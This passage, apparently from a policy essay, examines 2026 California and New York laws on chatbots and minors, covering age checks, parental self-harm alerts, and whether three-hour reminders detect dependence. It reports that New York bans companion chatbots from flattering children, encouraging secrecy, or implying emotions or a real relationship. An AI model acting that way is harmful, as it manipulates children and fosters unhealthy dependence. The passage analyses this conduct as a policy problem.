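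Two states went further in the autumn. California's Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, Adam's Law, on September 10. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. An operator that chose the second option would restrict every adult user too.

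New York's law, signed on October 28 and in force from January 1, bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) lists flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum objects that several categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends. Still, banning a harmful feature has an advantage over finding the users it harms, because nobody has to decide which children are at risk.

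California's parental alerts depend on detection, so false alarms matter there. Parents may reasonably accept many more false alarms about suicide risk than about dependence, because missing a suicidal child could be fatal. Applying the same rule to emotional attachment would send parents many mistaken alerts about a less urgent problem.

The three-hour reminders assume that dependence shows up as long sessions, which is doubtful. In a survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues, session length did not distinguish those who felt dependent, but feeling dependent correlated with frequency of use (0.53) and growth in use (0.35). Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws that treat long sessions as the sign of trouble. Someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day for four minutes each time uses it for two hours without a long session. A three-hour reminder would also have missed the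 man with five virtual lovers, who spent about two hours a day with them.

The survey doesn't show that the reminders are useless. It relied on self-reports from young adults, very few of whom used chatbots for companionship, whereas the laws deal mainly with companion chatbots and children. Reminders can also have other uses, such as keeping a child aware that no person is on the other end. But for a reminder meant to catch dependence, the number of visits and its growth over several months look like better triggers than the length of one session. Operators already have both numbers without reading any messages.
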